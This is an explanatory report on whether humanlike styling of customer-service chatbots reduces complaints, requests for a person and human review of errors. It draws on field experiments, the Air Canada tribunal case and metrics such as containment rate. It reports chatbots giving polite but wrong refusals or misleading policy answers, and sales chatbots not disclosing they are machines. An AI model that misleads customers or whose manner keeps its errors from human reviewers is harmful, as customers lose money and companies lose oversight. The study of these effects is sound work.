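# Does a humanlike style in customer-service chatbots reduce complaints, requests for a person and human review?

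## What are a humanlike style, an escalation and a human review?

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions in text or speech. On many company websites, it handles the first contact and a human agent takes the cases it cannot settle. Companies often give the chatbot a humanlike style, meaning features that make it seem like a person, such as a name, an avatar, small talk, humour or expressions of empathy. They hope customers will find it more pleasant and more effective. The style may also make customers less likely to complain or ask for a person. If it does, employees may never learn of some of the chatbot's mistakes.

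Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but extends the period to the end of January for purchases made in November and December. On 5 January, a customer asks the shop's chatbot for a refund on boots she bought on 24 November. The chatbot, which is named Sam and has a smiling avatar, replies that it is so sorry, that this must be disappointing, and that returns close after 30 days. The refusal is wrong because the extension covers her boots, but she thanks the chatbot and closes the window.

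Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, warns businesses about almost exactly this mistake. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that does not always account for an extended returns policy when deciding on refunds.

A person at the shop could still come across the refusal. The customer might remember the extended policy and ask in the chat to speak to a person. The software might pass her case to an agent under a shop rule about expensive items. She might write to the complaints department a week later, after a friend got a refund for the same boots. Or an employee who reads a few random conversations each week might open hers. If none of this happens, the shop keeps her money, and its records contain a short, polite conversation that ended with thanks.

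### What counts as humanlike

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits or a mind to something that is not human. Chatbot researchers also use the word for the design cues that encourage this. Identity cues, such as a name, a gender or a photograph, present the chatbot as an individual. Conversational manner is how messages are worded and delivered, including jokes, informal wording, a pause before the reply or typing dots. An empathy expression is a message in which the chatbot acknowledges or claims to share the customer's feelings.

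Acknowledging a feeling is different from claiming one, and real chatbots do both. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, gathered 395 cases of chatbot output that somebody had described as humanlike or harmful, and found 19 types of expression in them. Tessa, a chatbot from an American eating-disorders charity, acknowledged a feeling with "I understand that you're concerned about your weight and health." The companion app Replika claimed one with "I'm excited for you!" DeVrio and colleagues also point out that all language is fundamentally human. The "machinelike" chatbot in an experiment also writes in sentences, so it is only less humanlike than the chatbot it is compared with.

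*A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents* (Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues, 2019) instead sorts the cues into verbal, visual, auditory and invisible ones, with ten subcategories. A cue's effect can depend on which other cues accompany it. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises experiments by Seeger and colleagues in which nonverbal cues, such as typing indicators and emoticons, made a chatbot seem less human on their own but more human when combined with a name or a conversational style.

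So when two studies both report an effect of "humanlike" design, they may have tested quite different things:

- *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots*, a field experiment with an American clothing retailer, randomly varied humour, communication delays and social presence.
- *Humanizing chatbots* (2019) had 141 people discuss a camera purchase with a chat agent. It varied the visual cues, whether the agent carried the label of chatbot or human, and how closely its replies followed from what the customer had written.
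- *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) set a human photo against a picture of a computer, the name "David" against "bot#156", and a friendly tone with small talk against an analytical one.

In the camera experiment, as throughout this literature, a humanlike style is hard to separate from better performance. A chatbot whose replies follow closely from the customer's messages is more humanlike, but it is also a better chatbot. The definition in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) has the same problem, because it includes the ability to converse like a human alongside names and avatars. If complaints fall after a company installs a chatbot that is both friendlier and more capable, nobody can tell from the fall alone which change produced it.

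Hu, Acikgoz and Yu, in *The Physical, Emotional, and Autonomous Anthropomorphism of Service Chatbots*, think earlier findings conflict partly because researchers treated anthropomorphism as one dimension. In their experiments, cues that a chatbot could act autonomously raised satisfaction because customers saw it as more competent. Emotional cues made it seem warmer but didn't raise satisfaction in practical services, and strong emotional cues weakened the benefit of the autonomous ones. They measured satisfaction, not escalation, but their results are a good reason to check which cue a study changed.

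### Escalations and who sees them

An escalation is any step that moves a case from the chatbot to a person, whether by transfer, formal complaint or appeal.

| Escalation | What happens | Who sees the case |
|---|---|---|
| Requested transfer | The customer asks the chatbot for a human agent | The agent who picks up the conversation |
| Bot-initiated transfer | The system starts the transfer itself, for example because it is uncertain | The agent who picks up the conversation |
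| Formal complaint | The company or an outside body records the customer's dissatisfaction as a complaint | Complaints staff; in some industries a regulator receives the figures |
| Appeal | The customer asks someone with the power to change a decision to reconsider it | A more senior employee, an ombudsman or a tribunal |

Companies can usually tell the two kinds of transfer apart in their own data. Microsoft's guide to the statistics in its chatbot-building software, *Analyze conversational agents*, separates escalations that a user requested from those the system started, and divides the second group into intended and unintended. If a bank's rule sends any money transfer above $25,000 to an employee, that escalation is intended. A hand-over after three failed attempts at a task is unintended, and usually means the customer is stuck. Some transfers fit neither row of the table. In the field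 experiment at Alibaba reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), human workers could also step into a chat on their own initiative, before the monitoring algorithm called for them.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines a complaint broadly in its glossary, as any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction, "whether justified or not", that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. An angry message about a lost payment could therefore qualify as a formal complaint, but a request for an agent alone would not. Firms must report their complaint numbers to the FCA. Sainsbury's Bank, for instance, reports twice a year and has 30 business days after each half-year to do so.

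None of these steps guarantees a human review, in which a person examines what the chatbot said or did in a case. When Fin, a service chatbot from the software company Intercom, transfers a customer, the agent receives a summary in an internal note, according to Intercom. An agent who reads in the note that the boots are outside the returns period may well repeat the refusal. Microsoft counts a session as escalated in its statistics even if the customer never reaches a live agent.

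A Canadian refund dispute shows that a customer can speak to a person long before a person reviews the chatbot's answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, consulted Air Canada's chatbot, which said that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline did not accept claims after travel. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt also telephoned a representative that day to ask how large the discount would be. The tribunal had no evidence that the representative said anything about claiming later, and the chatbot's mistake went uncorrected. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, corresponded with the airline over the winter, and sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. The human review came three days later, 89 days after the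 chat, when a representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still had to go to the tribunal to get the money, and it ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case bears on how human review comes about, not on style.

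### From error to review

For a customer to bring about the review of a chatbot's error, the customer must notice that something is wrong, decide to speak up and find a route to a person, and that person must then examine what the chatbot did. The process can stop at any of these steps, and multiplying the rates for each step would give the share of errors that reach review. An unreported error is one about which the customer neither complains nor asks for a person.

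Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, described how an injury becomes a legal dispute through naming (seeing that one has suffered harm), blaming (holding somebody responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). They wrote that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most drop out early. Their example is shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once the workers saw their breathing as a problem. This evidence comes from consumer and legal problems of the 1970s, so it gives the order of the steps for chatbots but not how often customers reach each one.

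The customer with the boots doesn't get past the naming stage, because she takes the 30-day limit as a fact about the shop and sees nothing to complain about. The error in Moffatt's case was easier to discover, since customers find out that a promise was wrong when they try to collect on it but may never find out that a refusal was wrong.

How a chatbot fails also matters. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) compared a chatbot that accurately reported when it could not handle a request with one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. Customers of the first chatbot learn of a failure at once, while customers of the second, like the boots customer, have to work it out themselves.

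A friendly manner could plausibly make customers less likely to notice a problem, if a warm reply seems more trustworthy, or less likely to speak up, if objecting to something so polite feels rude. It can't give customers a way to reach a person if the company hasn't provided one. Whether one exists depends on the company and, in some places, on the law.

A random audit is human review of randomly selected conversations, whether or not the customer escalated, so it does not depend on the customer's part of the chain. Felstiner and colleagues noted that asking people whether they have suffered an injury may change what they perceive, but that a researcher can sometimes find the injury in documents, as with unfair loan contracts. Similarly, an auditor could find the wrong refusal by comparing the chat transcript with the returns policy, without contacting the customer. The CMA recommends that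 someone with appropriate experience regularly review exchanges about refunds, though it does not specify how to select them.

### The containment rate

Companies tend to watch the containment rate, or deflection rate, most closely. This is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent. *What is chatbot containment rate*, by the vendor Decagon, calls it the primary efficiency metric for automated service. If 1,000 customers start a chat and 730 finish without requesting a human, the rate is 73%. By Decagon's benchmarks, average AI chatbots have rates of 40–55% and the best have rates of 70–80%.

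Containment is attractive because it saves money. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a trial of an AI sales agent, reports a cost per conversation of $0.06 for the AI and $3.40 for a human. If customer service conversations cost about the same as these sales conversations, and every transfer costs as much as a full human conversation, then 1,000 conversations cost $3,400 with human agents alone and about $978 with a chatbot that contains 73% of them and transfers the rest. Each further percentage point of containment saves another $34.

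The containment rate counts customers who gave up along with those whose problems were solved. Wonderchat's *Containment Rate* (2026) says it measures "cost avoidance rather than customer outcome". In Decagon's example, the rate is 73% whether 700 of the 730 contained customers got what they needed or only 400 did. The boots customer also counts as contained.

Some companies try to count resolutions instead, but these counts can include customers who left without confirming that their problem was solved. Microsoft's "resolved implied" category, in its newer generative chatbots, covers sessions that time out with no unfinished plan waiting for the user's input. Intercom charges companies $0.99 for each resolution by its chatbot, Fin, and counts an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, even if the customer is frustrated. Intercom therefore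 earns money when a customer leaves silently but not when one asks for a person. However, it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, and it advises companies to set rules that hand frustrated customers over to a person.

The resolution rate also depends on which conversations are counted. When Fin's rate stopped including conversations in which company rules had given the chatbot no chance to answer, the rate in Intercom's worked example rose from 33% to 50%, even though the chatbot had resolved the same 250 conversations.

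Customers report worse results from chatbots than Decagon's benchmarks show. In a survey of 400 people by Kagan and colleagues, chatbots had resolved 34–42% of the requests that respondents recalled, against 79–87% for live agents. The survey and the benchmarks cover different chatbots, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Surveys can also be incomplete. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog inside the US tax agency, criticises the agency's telephone surveys for missing some kinds of contact, particularly unsuccessful ones.

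### Three separate claims

The worry about friendly chatbots combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that a humanlike style lowers escalation, meaning that customers complain or ask for a person less often when the same chatbot makes the same errors in a more humanlike style. Only a comparison that changes the chatbot's style but not its abilities can test this. Transfers started by the chatbot may also count as escalations. By default, Fin hands a customer over when it detects frustration, so a style that soothes people could reduce those transfers too.

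Lower escalation can also hide errors, depending on which customers stop asking for an agent. The company loses little if they are mostly people who got correct answers and just prefer talking to a human. But if they got wrong answers, the company won't learn of those errors unless random audits catch them.

The last is that someone who watches escalation rates can spot the problem. This looks the shakiest of the three, because a company would see the same fall in escalations whether its chatbot had improved or its customers had stopped objecting. To tell which has happened, the company needs a count of errors that does not depend on customers speaking up.

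## What happened to complaints and requests for a person when companies deployed conversational AI?

Several companies have let researchers study what their customers do when conversational AI replaces a recorded menu or a human agent. Some of these studies count formal complaints. None changed only the AI's style, so they are only indirect evidence on whether a humanlike style lowers escalation.

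### From a keypad menu to a voice

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecommunications company that replaced its interactive voice response system with a voice-based AI. In the old system, callers chose from a recorded menu by pressing keys. With the AI, they say what they want in their own words and it answers.

The study was a natural field experiment, in which people encounter a change in everyday life without knowing they are being studied. A phone company can run one by, for example, sending callers whose numbers end in certain digits to the new system and the rest to the old menu. Wang and colleagues looked at how long calls lasted, how often customers wanted a human agent and how often they complained.

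Complaints fell and stayed down. Requests for a person and the time callers spent with the AI both rose at first, but these increases were temporary. A manager's early judgment of the AI would therefore have depended on whether they tracked complaints or requests for a person.

This result counts against the simplest version of the worry about friendly machines, that a pleasant voice talks callers out of objecting. If that had happened, requests for a person would probably have fallen along with complaints, but they rose for a time. The extra requests may have prevented some complaints, because a caller who gets an agent to fix the problem during the call has less reason to complain afterwards. But they can't fully explain the drop in complaints, which lasted after the rise in requests had faded.

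The same team's 2020 working paper, *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, and its conference version, *Effects of Voice-Based AI in Customer Service* (2020), reported no statistically significant increase in requests for a person, meaning that any rise was small enough to be due to chance. This was despite the AI presumably making it easier to get transferred. A short-lived rise can disappear in an average over a longer period, which may be why only the 2023 article reports one. No version reports that requests fell.

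How far complaints fell depended on the request and the customer. For simple requests, complaints fell among both experienced and inexperienced customers. For complex ones, customers complained less once they had experience of the AI, which Wang and colleagues attribute to learning. Callers may have learned how to phrase a request so that the machine understood it. They may also have learned that arguing with it was pointless, in which case fewer complaints would not mean better service. Complaints fell more among older customers, women and people who had often used the keypad menu. For that last group, relief at losing the menu is at least as likely an explanation as the appeal of the new voice.

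When the AI failed to recognise what callers said, they complained more and asked for a person more often. Callers usually notice this kind of failure at once, because the machine asks them to repeat themselves or starts talking about the wrong thing. Human review of an error depends partly on customers speaking up, and this finding supports the view that they still do so with a talking machine when they notice a failure. It doesn't cover errors that callers miss, such as a confident wrong answer about roaming charges. Those errors matter more with today's chatbots, which run on large language models and can give wrong answers in fluent sentences.

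### Emotion and complaints in 285,106 calls

Even customers who sound unhappy rarely complain. In *Does Customers' Emotion toward Voice-Based Service AI Cause Negative Reactions?* (2022), Li, Liu and colleagues analysed 285,106 conversations between a large Chinese telecom company's voice AI and its customers. Customers complained after 1,665 of the conversations, or 0.58%. The conversations took place in February 2019, a few weeks after the AI replaced the company's keypad menu. Luning Liu is also an author of the papers by Wang and colleagues, so all the papers may well describe the same company.

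Li and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to classify the emotion in the text of each conversation as positive, neutral or negative. They report complaint rates of 0.8%, 17.25% and 26.05% for the three groups, in a sample where complaints were overrepresented. Statistical models can give biased results when the event of interest is very rare, so Li and colleagues kept all 1,665 conversations that led to a complaint but only 8,325 of the 283,441 that did not. As a result, one in six conversations in the sample led to a complaint, compared with 0.58% of all conversations.

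Multiplying a group's complaint rate in the sample by its number of sampled conversations gives its number of complaints. Dividing that by all the conversations in the group gives the true rate. For negative conversations, 26.05% of 741 is 193 complaints, and 193 out of 20,060 is 0.96%.

| Emotion | Complaints, from the rebalanced sample | All conversations | Share that led to a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
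| Positive | 0.8% of 748 = 6 | 25,205 | 0.02% |
| Neutral | 17.25% of 8,501 = 1,466 | 239,841 | 0.61% |
| Negative | 26.05% of 741 = 193 | 20,060 | 0.96% |

The three counts add up to 1,665, so the conversion accounts for every complaint.

On the converted figures, more than 99% of the negative conversations led to no complaint. Neutral conversations were so common that they produced 88% of all complaints, so a company that reviewed only the calls rated negative would have missed most of the customers who complained. RoBERTa may have rated some unhappy callers as neutral because it analysed only their words, and an annoyed customer who speaks curtly can look neutral in a transcript.

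Positive conversations hardly ever led to a complaint, so a humanlike style might reduce complaints if it puts customers in a better mood. But mood also depends on how the call went. A caller whose bill the AI has just corrected is pleased and has nothing to complain about. The boots customer, who thanked the chatbot for a wrong refusal, might also be counted as positive, and the data don't distinguish her from the caller with the corrected bill.

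To make the groups more comparable, Li and colleagues matched each negative or positive conversation with a neutral one of similar length, from a caller of similar age, gender, location and time as a customer. The differences remained. Among the matched conversations, which again came from the rebalanced sample, 26.05% of the negative ones led to a complaint, compared with 6.76% of their neutral matches. Of the positive ones, 0.8% led to a complaint, compared with 6.15% of their neutral matches. Another 328,380 conversations from March gave similar results.

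Matching can only account for differences that the company recorded, though, and the paper's sensitivity test suggests that the result for negative emotion is fragile. An unmeasured factor that changed the odds of a conversation being negative by about 20% could make the difference statistically insignificant. The seriousness of the customer's problem could easily have an effect that large, since someone who has had no internet for a week is more likely to sound upset and to complain, whatever the machine sounds like.

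The study also does not compare styles, since every caller spoke to the same AI. Li and colleagues describe most AI applications of the time as having no empathy and being unable to respond to customers' emotions. They link mood to complaining, but whether a chatbot's manner can change the mood of a customer with an unsolved problem is a separate question.

### Supervised AI at Alibaba

In the two telephone studies, customers decided whether to complain. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports a field experiment at Alibaba that deals mostly with transfers that the bot initiated. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, an AI agent built on a large language model handled routine chats while a human worker supervised it and took over when necessary.

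Alibaba randomised which workers supervised the AI. It did not randomise customers or the AI's manner. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 workers supervised the AI in the chats it was eligible to handle and answered their other chats themselves, while another 345 workers answered all their chats themselves. The experiment therefore compares a supervised AI with a person, whereas the telephone study by Wang and colleagues compared an AI with a menu.

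Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats were eligible for the AI. Those chats became about 15% shorter, and customers' ratings of them fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. (The paper's figure of 16.8% for the change in length is a logarithmic coefficient read directly as a percentage, which overstates the decrease.) Ratings of the other chats rose slightly, apparently because workers could give them more attention. The average rating across all chats showed no significant change, so a manager who looked only at that average would have missed the drop in the eligible chats.

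The researchers also measured the share of customers who came back with the same issue within seven days, which they treat as a sign that the first chat had not solved it. In the AI's chats, this share did not change significantly in the main analysis, though it rose by 2.5 percentage points when they grouped the data by hour instead of by day. Repeat contact is a better measure of success than containment because it includes some of the customers who left without a solution, but it still misses anyone who accepts a wrong refusal and never returns.

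About 65% of the AI's chats reached a human worker, by one of three routes. In a technical escalation, the monitoring software detected a request beyond what the AI could do. In an emotional escalation, it detected frustration or doubts about the service. Workers could also step in on their own judgement. To see how customers fared in each case, the researchers paired 11,069 of the AI's 11,507 chats with similar ones that control workers had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on a dozen variables, including the topic and the mood of the customer's first message.

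| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.86 |

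(The shares cover only the AI chats with a match, and the other columns show the difference from the matched human chats. The lengths are converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients.)

Ratings fell almost as far in chats with no escalation, where the software raised no alarm and no worker saw a reason to step in, as in chats where customers had become visibly frustrated. A company that counted every unescalated chat as a success would have been wrong about many of these customers' feelings. They came back no more often than customers in the matched human chats, so the researchers suspect that customers rated the AI lower for the way it communicated and not for its solutions. That guess is reasonable, but the researchers reached it by elimination, and only about one in six of the unescalated chats had a rating.

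The researchers also used a language model to score how negative the customer sounded in each round of a chat, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe). Technical escalations and takeovers by workers mostly came early, while negative feeling was still moderate, and emotional escalations came late, after a lot of negative feeling had built up.

Workers then put less effort into these late cases. They sent 8.9 messages on average, against 10.0 after a technical escalation. They scored lower for seeking information and for offering solutions, and the model classified 44% of them as proactive, against 58%. Their empathy score was about the same, so the most obviously upset customers got as much sympathy as anyone else but less investigation of their problem. The researchers think workers saw little hope of rescuing these chats. This is discouraging for anyone who counts on transfers to expose a chatbot's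 errors, because a case can reach a person without getting a proper human review.

In an example chat from the paper's appendix, a transfer works as it should. A customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. The AI wrote that it was deeply sorry and then, after a check, that there was no issue with the refund. The customer asked where the money was. A human worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee and arranged to return it, and the customer's negative score went from 2 back to 1. The AI had been wrong much as politely as the chatbot in the boots example, but this customer knew how much money was missing.

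Some of the 0.93-point gap for escalated chats comes from how the chats were selected. Each pair of chats began alike, but whether an escalation counted as emotional depended on how the AI's chat went after that. A chat that went badly was therefore compared with one that may have gone well. The experiment also has no figures on requested transfers or formal complaints, so it cannot show whether customers became less inclined to ask for a person. It shows only that many were dissatisfied without triggering an alert.

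### When AI helps a human agent

In other well-known field studies, AI suggested replies to human agents. These studies differ from chatbot deployments because a person was already reading the conversation, so the customer had no need to ask for one. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that such an assistant let technical-support agents resolve more cases per hour, with larger gains for the less skilled. Zhang and Narayandas followed 138 agents through more than 250,000 conversations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, AI suggestions made agents reply 22% faster and write more empathetic messages, but hardly improved the mood of customers with repeat complaints, whose troubles came from faults such as recurring delivery problems. In Alibaba's trial of an assistant,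 Ni and colleagues found faster service and higher ratings, but no significant change in how many customers returned with the same issue within three days. Customers can therefore give better ratings without having their problems solved more often.

### Better service or quieter customers?

The lasting fall in complaints at the telecom company comes closest to the effect that worries critics of friendly chatbots. It also has the most alternative explanations, because the company changed several things at once when it dropped the keypad menu. Callers could say what they wanted instead of choosing from a list, and the new system could probably handle some requests that the old menu didn't cover. Asking for a human agent presumably became easier. The new system also held a conversation, which is itself a humanlike feature.

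Suppose a call centre's old menu mishandles 400 of its 10,000 monthly calls, and 15% of the affected callers complain. That makes 60 complaints and 340 unreported errors a month. The company installs a voice AI, and complaints drop to 30. The drop alone doesn't show whether the AI makes fewer errors or callers report a smaller share of them. The AI may mishandle only 200 calls while callers complain at the same rate, which leaves 170 errors unreported. Or it may still mishandle 400 calls, but its manner halves the share of affected callers who complain, which raises unreported errors to 370.

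To tell these cases apart, the company would need to count the mishandled calls under both systems. Wang and colleagues identified the AI's speech-recognition failures, but the old keypad menu didn't use speech recognition, so there is no equivalent figure for it. They also tracked call length, requests for a person and complaints, but these don't measure how many calls were mishandled.

On balance, the findings favour better service as the main explanation. Callers complained more when the AI failed to understand them, so they were reacting to how well it worked. If a pleasant voice had pacified them, they might also have asked for a person less often, but they didn't. Still, the AI could have both served callers better and made them more forgiving, and this experiment can't show how much of the fall in complaints came from each.

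Changes in how easily customers can reach an agent also make the figures harder to interpret. Making agents easier to reach raises the number of requests even if customers are no less happy with the chatbot, and it may lower complaints because agents fix problems during the call. If a company hides the option to reach an agent, requests can fall while customers become angrier. So if a company introduces a friendly chatbot and makes the "speak to an agent" button less visible at the same time, requests could fall because customers can't find the button, even if the chatbot hasn't made them any happier.

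Some improvements are hard to classify as either style or ability. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Kenan-Flagler researcher unlocks secret to better bots* (2026) describes a project by Xu, a researcher at its business school, and the doctoral student Shuai Hao with a large e-commerce company that already used chatbots. They enabled the voice chatbot to predict which package a customer was calling about and begin the call by asking about it. This may well make the chatbot seem more like a person, since an attentive human agent might do the same, but it also saves the caller from explaining which order she means. If complaints fell after such a change, either effect could be responsible.

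## Does making the same chatbot more humanlike change what customers do?

An experiment can separate the effect of a chatbot's style from that of its abilities by keeping its job the same and randomly varying how human it seems. Several research teams have done this in ordinary service, before anything has gone wrong, and found that more people completed a sale, agreed to a favour or stayed on a call when the chatbot seemed more human. None of these behaviours is an escalation, and some are a better guide than others to whether a customer would ask for a person.

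### A chatbot that buys used clothes

In late 2018, an American retailer of women's used clothing replaced its web form and staff emails with a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Customers described the clothes they wanted to sell, and the chatbot offered a price. Those who accepted gave their name, address and phone number and received a shipping label.

In *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray report an experiment with the chatbot they built. They randomly gave each customer none, some or all of three humanlike features. The first, "social presence", combined a human name such as Teddy, casual wording, typing indicators and read receipts. The second delayed messages as if somebody were typing them at 70 words a minute. The third, humour, was a joke just before the offer. Customers without this feature waited five seconds instead.

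About 2.6% of customers completed a sale when the chatbot had no humanlike features. The rate was 6.7 percentage points higher with one feature, 5.0 points higher with two and 10.8 points higher with all three. Only the increase with all three features was statistically significant at the 5% level.

These estimates are based on only 27 sales among 323 customers. If about half of customers got each feature, about 40 got none, and a 2.6% sales rate among them is one sale. A second experiment, in the summer of 2019, is more convincing. It compared social presence alone with no humanlike features among 546 customers, and the sales rate was about 5 percentage points higher with social presence (p = 0.046). The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

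The gap between the versions widened as the chatbot's questions became more personal. With all three features, customers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to give the size of their box, a difference that could easily be chance, but 13.6 points more likely to give their legal name and phone number. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people trust a humanlike chatbot with more information, though they call this analysis exploratory. The features probably didn't work by convincing customers that the chatbot was a person. When 54 paid online workers rated either the most humanlike version or a real person on a six-point scale of humanlikeness, the chatbot averaged 2.97 and the people 3.93.

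A completed sale is only weak evidence that a customer wouldn't ask for a person. It shows that the customer was willing to continue with the chatbot, and so may have had less reason to want one. But a seller who loses interest can close the window and keep her clothes, while a customer whose refund the chatbot has refused would lose money by leaving, so she may have more reason to ask for a person.

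### Why customers might bargain harder

The retailer normally offered $3.50 per item, and the chatbot added or subtracted a random amount. Each extra dollar per item raised the completion rate by 21.1 points more among customers whose chatbot had all three humanlike features than among customers of the plain chatbot.

The humanlike chatbot's advantage depended heavily on the offer. The same statistical model gives an advantage of 10.9 points at the usual price, and implies one of about 21 points at $4.00 an item and less than half a point at $3.00. These figures are rough because the model fits straight lines to very few sales, but they suggest that the humanlike features did little for a poor offer.

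Schanke and colleagues think a humanlike chatbot puts customers in a mindset of judging fairness or negotiating. They draw on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players reject offers of 20% about half the time, even though they would gain by accepting. In some experiments they rejected low offers less often when a computer made them, perhaps because a computer can't intend to cheat. By this reasoning, a low offer from "Teddy" looks more like an attempt to take advantage than the same offer from an automated service.

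This is an interpretation, since Schanke and colleagues did not ask sellers whether the offers seemed fair. They also cite an ultimatum-game experiment with the opposite result, in which people rejected offers from computers more often than offers from people. Another possible explanation is that so few people sold clothes to the plain chatbot that a lower offer could not reduce sales much further.

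If the fairness account is right, a humanlike style could lead customers to object more as well as comply more. They might see a refused refund from Sam as a decision they can argue with, rather than as a machine applying a rule. But this applies only to results that customers recognise as bad, such as a low offer for a coat, and not to the boots customer's refusal. The style might therefore increase complaints about poor offers without increasing complaints about errors that customers don't notice.

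### Doing a chatbot a favour

In the experiment reported in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2020), participants asked a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. One version only answered the question. The other also introduced itself as Alex, asked how the participant was, responded with some empathy and said goodbye. Both versions then asked the participant to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes.

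63% of participants who used the plain chatbot agreed, compared with 84% of those who used Alex. Some participants first received a smaller request, to rate the chat from one to five stars. This is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small favour prepares people for a larger one. In those groups, 77% of plain chatbot users and 95% of Alex users agreed.

The humanlike version raised the share of people who complied by a third, from 63% to 84%. Adam and colleagues describe people who met it as almost four times as likely to comply, which overstates the result because the figure is a ratio of odds.

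The analysis also included only 153 of the 308 people who started. The researchers removed 97 for failing checks on whether they had noticed, for example, that the chatbot gave its name or asked how they were. They also removed 22 who declined the star rating. This makes the foot-in-the-door technique look more effective, since somebody who won't click on a star will probably refuse a questionnaire too. Removing those 22 doesn't affect the comparison without the small request, 63% against 84%.

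Alex also asked for help more personally, saying that the feedback would help it improve, while the plain version spoke of improving the interaction in general. That appeal may explain part of the difference. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants reported more empathy for a chatbot with a human identity, and more for one that expressed a lot of emotion, but nonverbal expressions made no difference. The average score for sharing the chatbot's feelings was 4.34 with a human identity and 3.71 without one.

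This kind of goodwill could make a customer reluctant to tell Sam that his answer is no good. It is the most direct evidence in these experiments that people hold back out of politeness. But agreeing to a favour takes a few minutes, while accepting a wrong refusal may cost the customer the price of a pair of boots, so the same person could easily agree to the favour and still dispute the refusal. Customers can also report bad answers in a feedback questionnaire, so if a humanlike chatbot persuades more of them to fill one in, the company may hear about more of its errors. Compliance is therefore a poor substitute for a count of requests for a person, and it could even rise and fall with complaints.

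### Filler words on the phone

A much larger trial took place on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that uses a voice chatbot to call truck drivers and offer them loads. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. Some versions included interjections such as "well" and "super", some included fillers such as "that, uh", and some began with the chatbot saying it was an AI.

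According to the trial's online appendix, roughly 85% of drivers responded to the ordinary chatbot. The AI announcement lowered that share by 11.1 percentage points, while fillers raised it by 7.3. Fillers also raised the share of drivers interested in the load by 19.7 points, from roughly 35%.

Combining fillers and interjections with the announcement had mixed results. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* describes the benefits of humanlike speech as similar with or without the announcement. That holds for interest in the load, which rose by 15.0 points with the announcement and 13.3 without it. But the response rate rose by 7.3 points without the announcement and by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points with it. The humanlike speech made up for the responses lost to the announcement but didn't add many more.

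A driver who expressed interest in a load could be counted as complying with the chatbot, but was also agreeing to a call from a human dispatcher or a supplier. In the sample recordings, drivers ask how much the job pays, and the chatbot replies that someone will discuss the price with them later. Humanlike speech therefore sent more drivers on to a human. A company that counted these hand-overs as escalations would have concluded that the style increased escalations, even though the drivers weren't objecting to anything. These calls show how much the meaning of an outcome depends on what the customer is there to do.

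### When customers know that people are involved

Several studies have examined the effect of telling customers that an agent is a machine. In a trial by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose they were machines sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) note in *More Than a Bot?* that disclosure reduced purchases. They tested the opposite kind of disclosure, telling customers that people work behind a chatbot.

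The field experiment took place in February 2019 at a multinational telecommunications company. The chat agent introduced itself to everyone as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". If the software was more than 95% confident that it understood a message, Lisa sent a prepared reply. Otherwise the message went to an employee, who could approve Lisa's suggested reply, edit it or write a new one. Until the experiment, customers had no way of knowing that employees handled some of the messages.

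The company randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. The first group read in the welcome message that a human colleague would answer if Lisa could not. The second saw a message about the colleague only when an employee stepped in, the third received both messages, and the fourth received neither.

Gnewuch and colleagues then read all the chats and counted explicit requests for an employee. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to measuring requested transfers. Customers asked for an employee in only 3.3% of chats, but those who learned about the colleague in the welcome message asked more often (p < 0.001).

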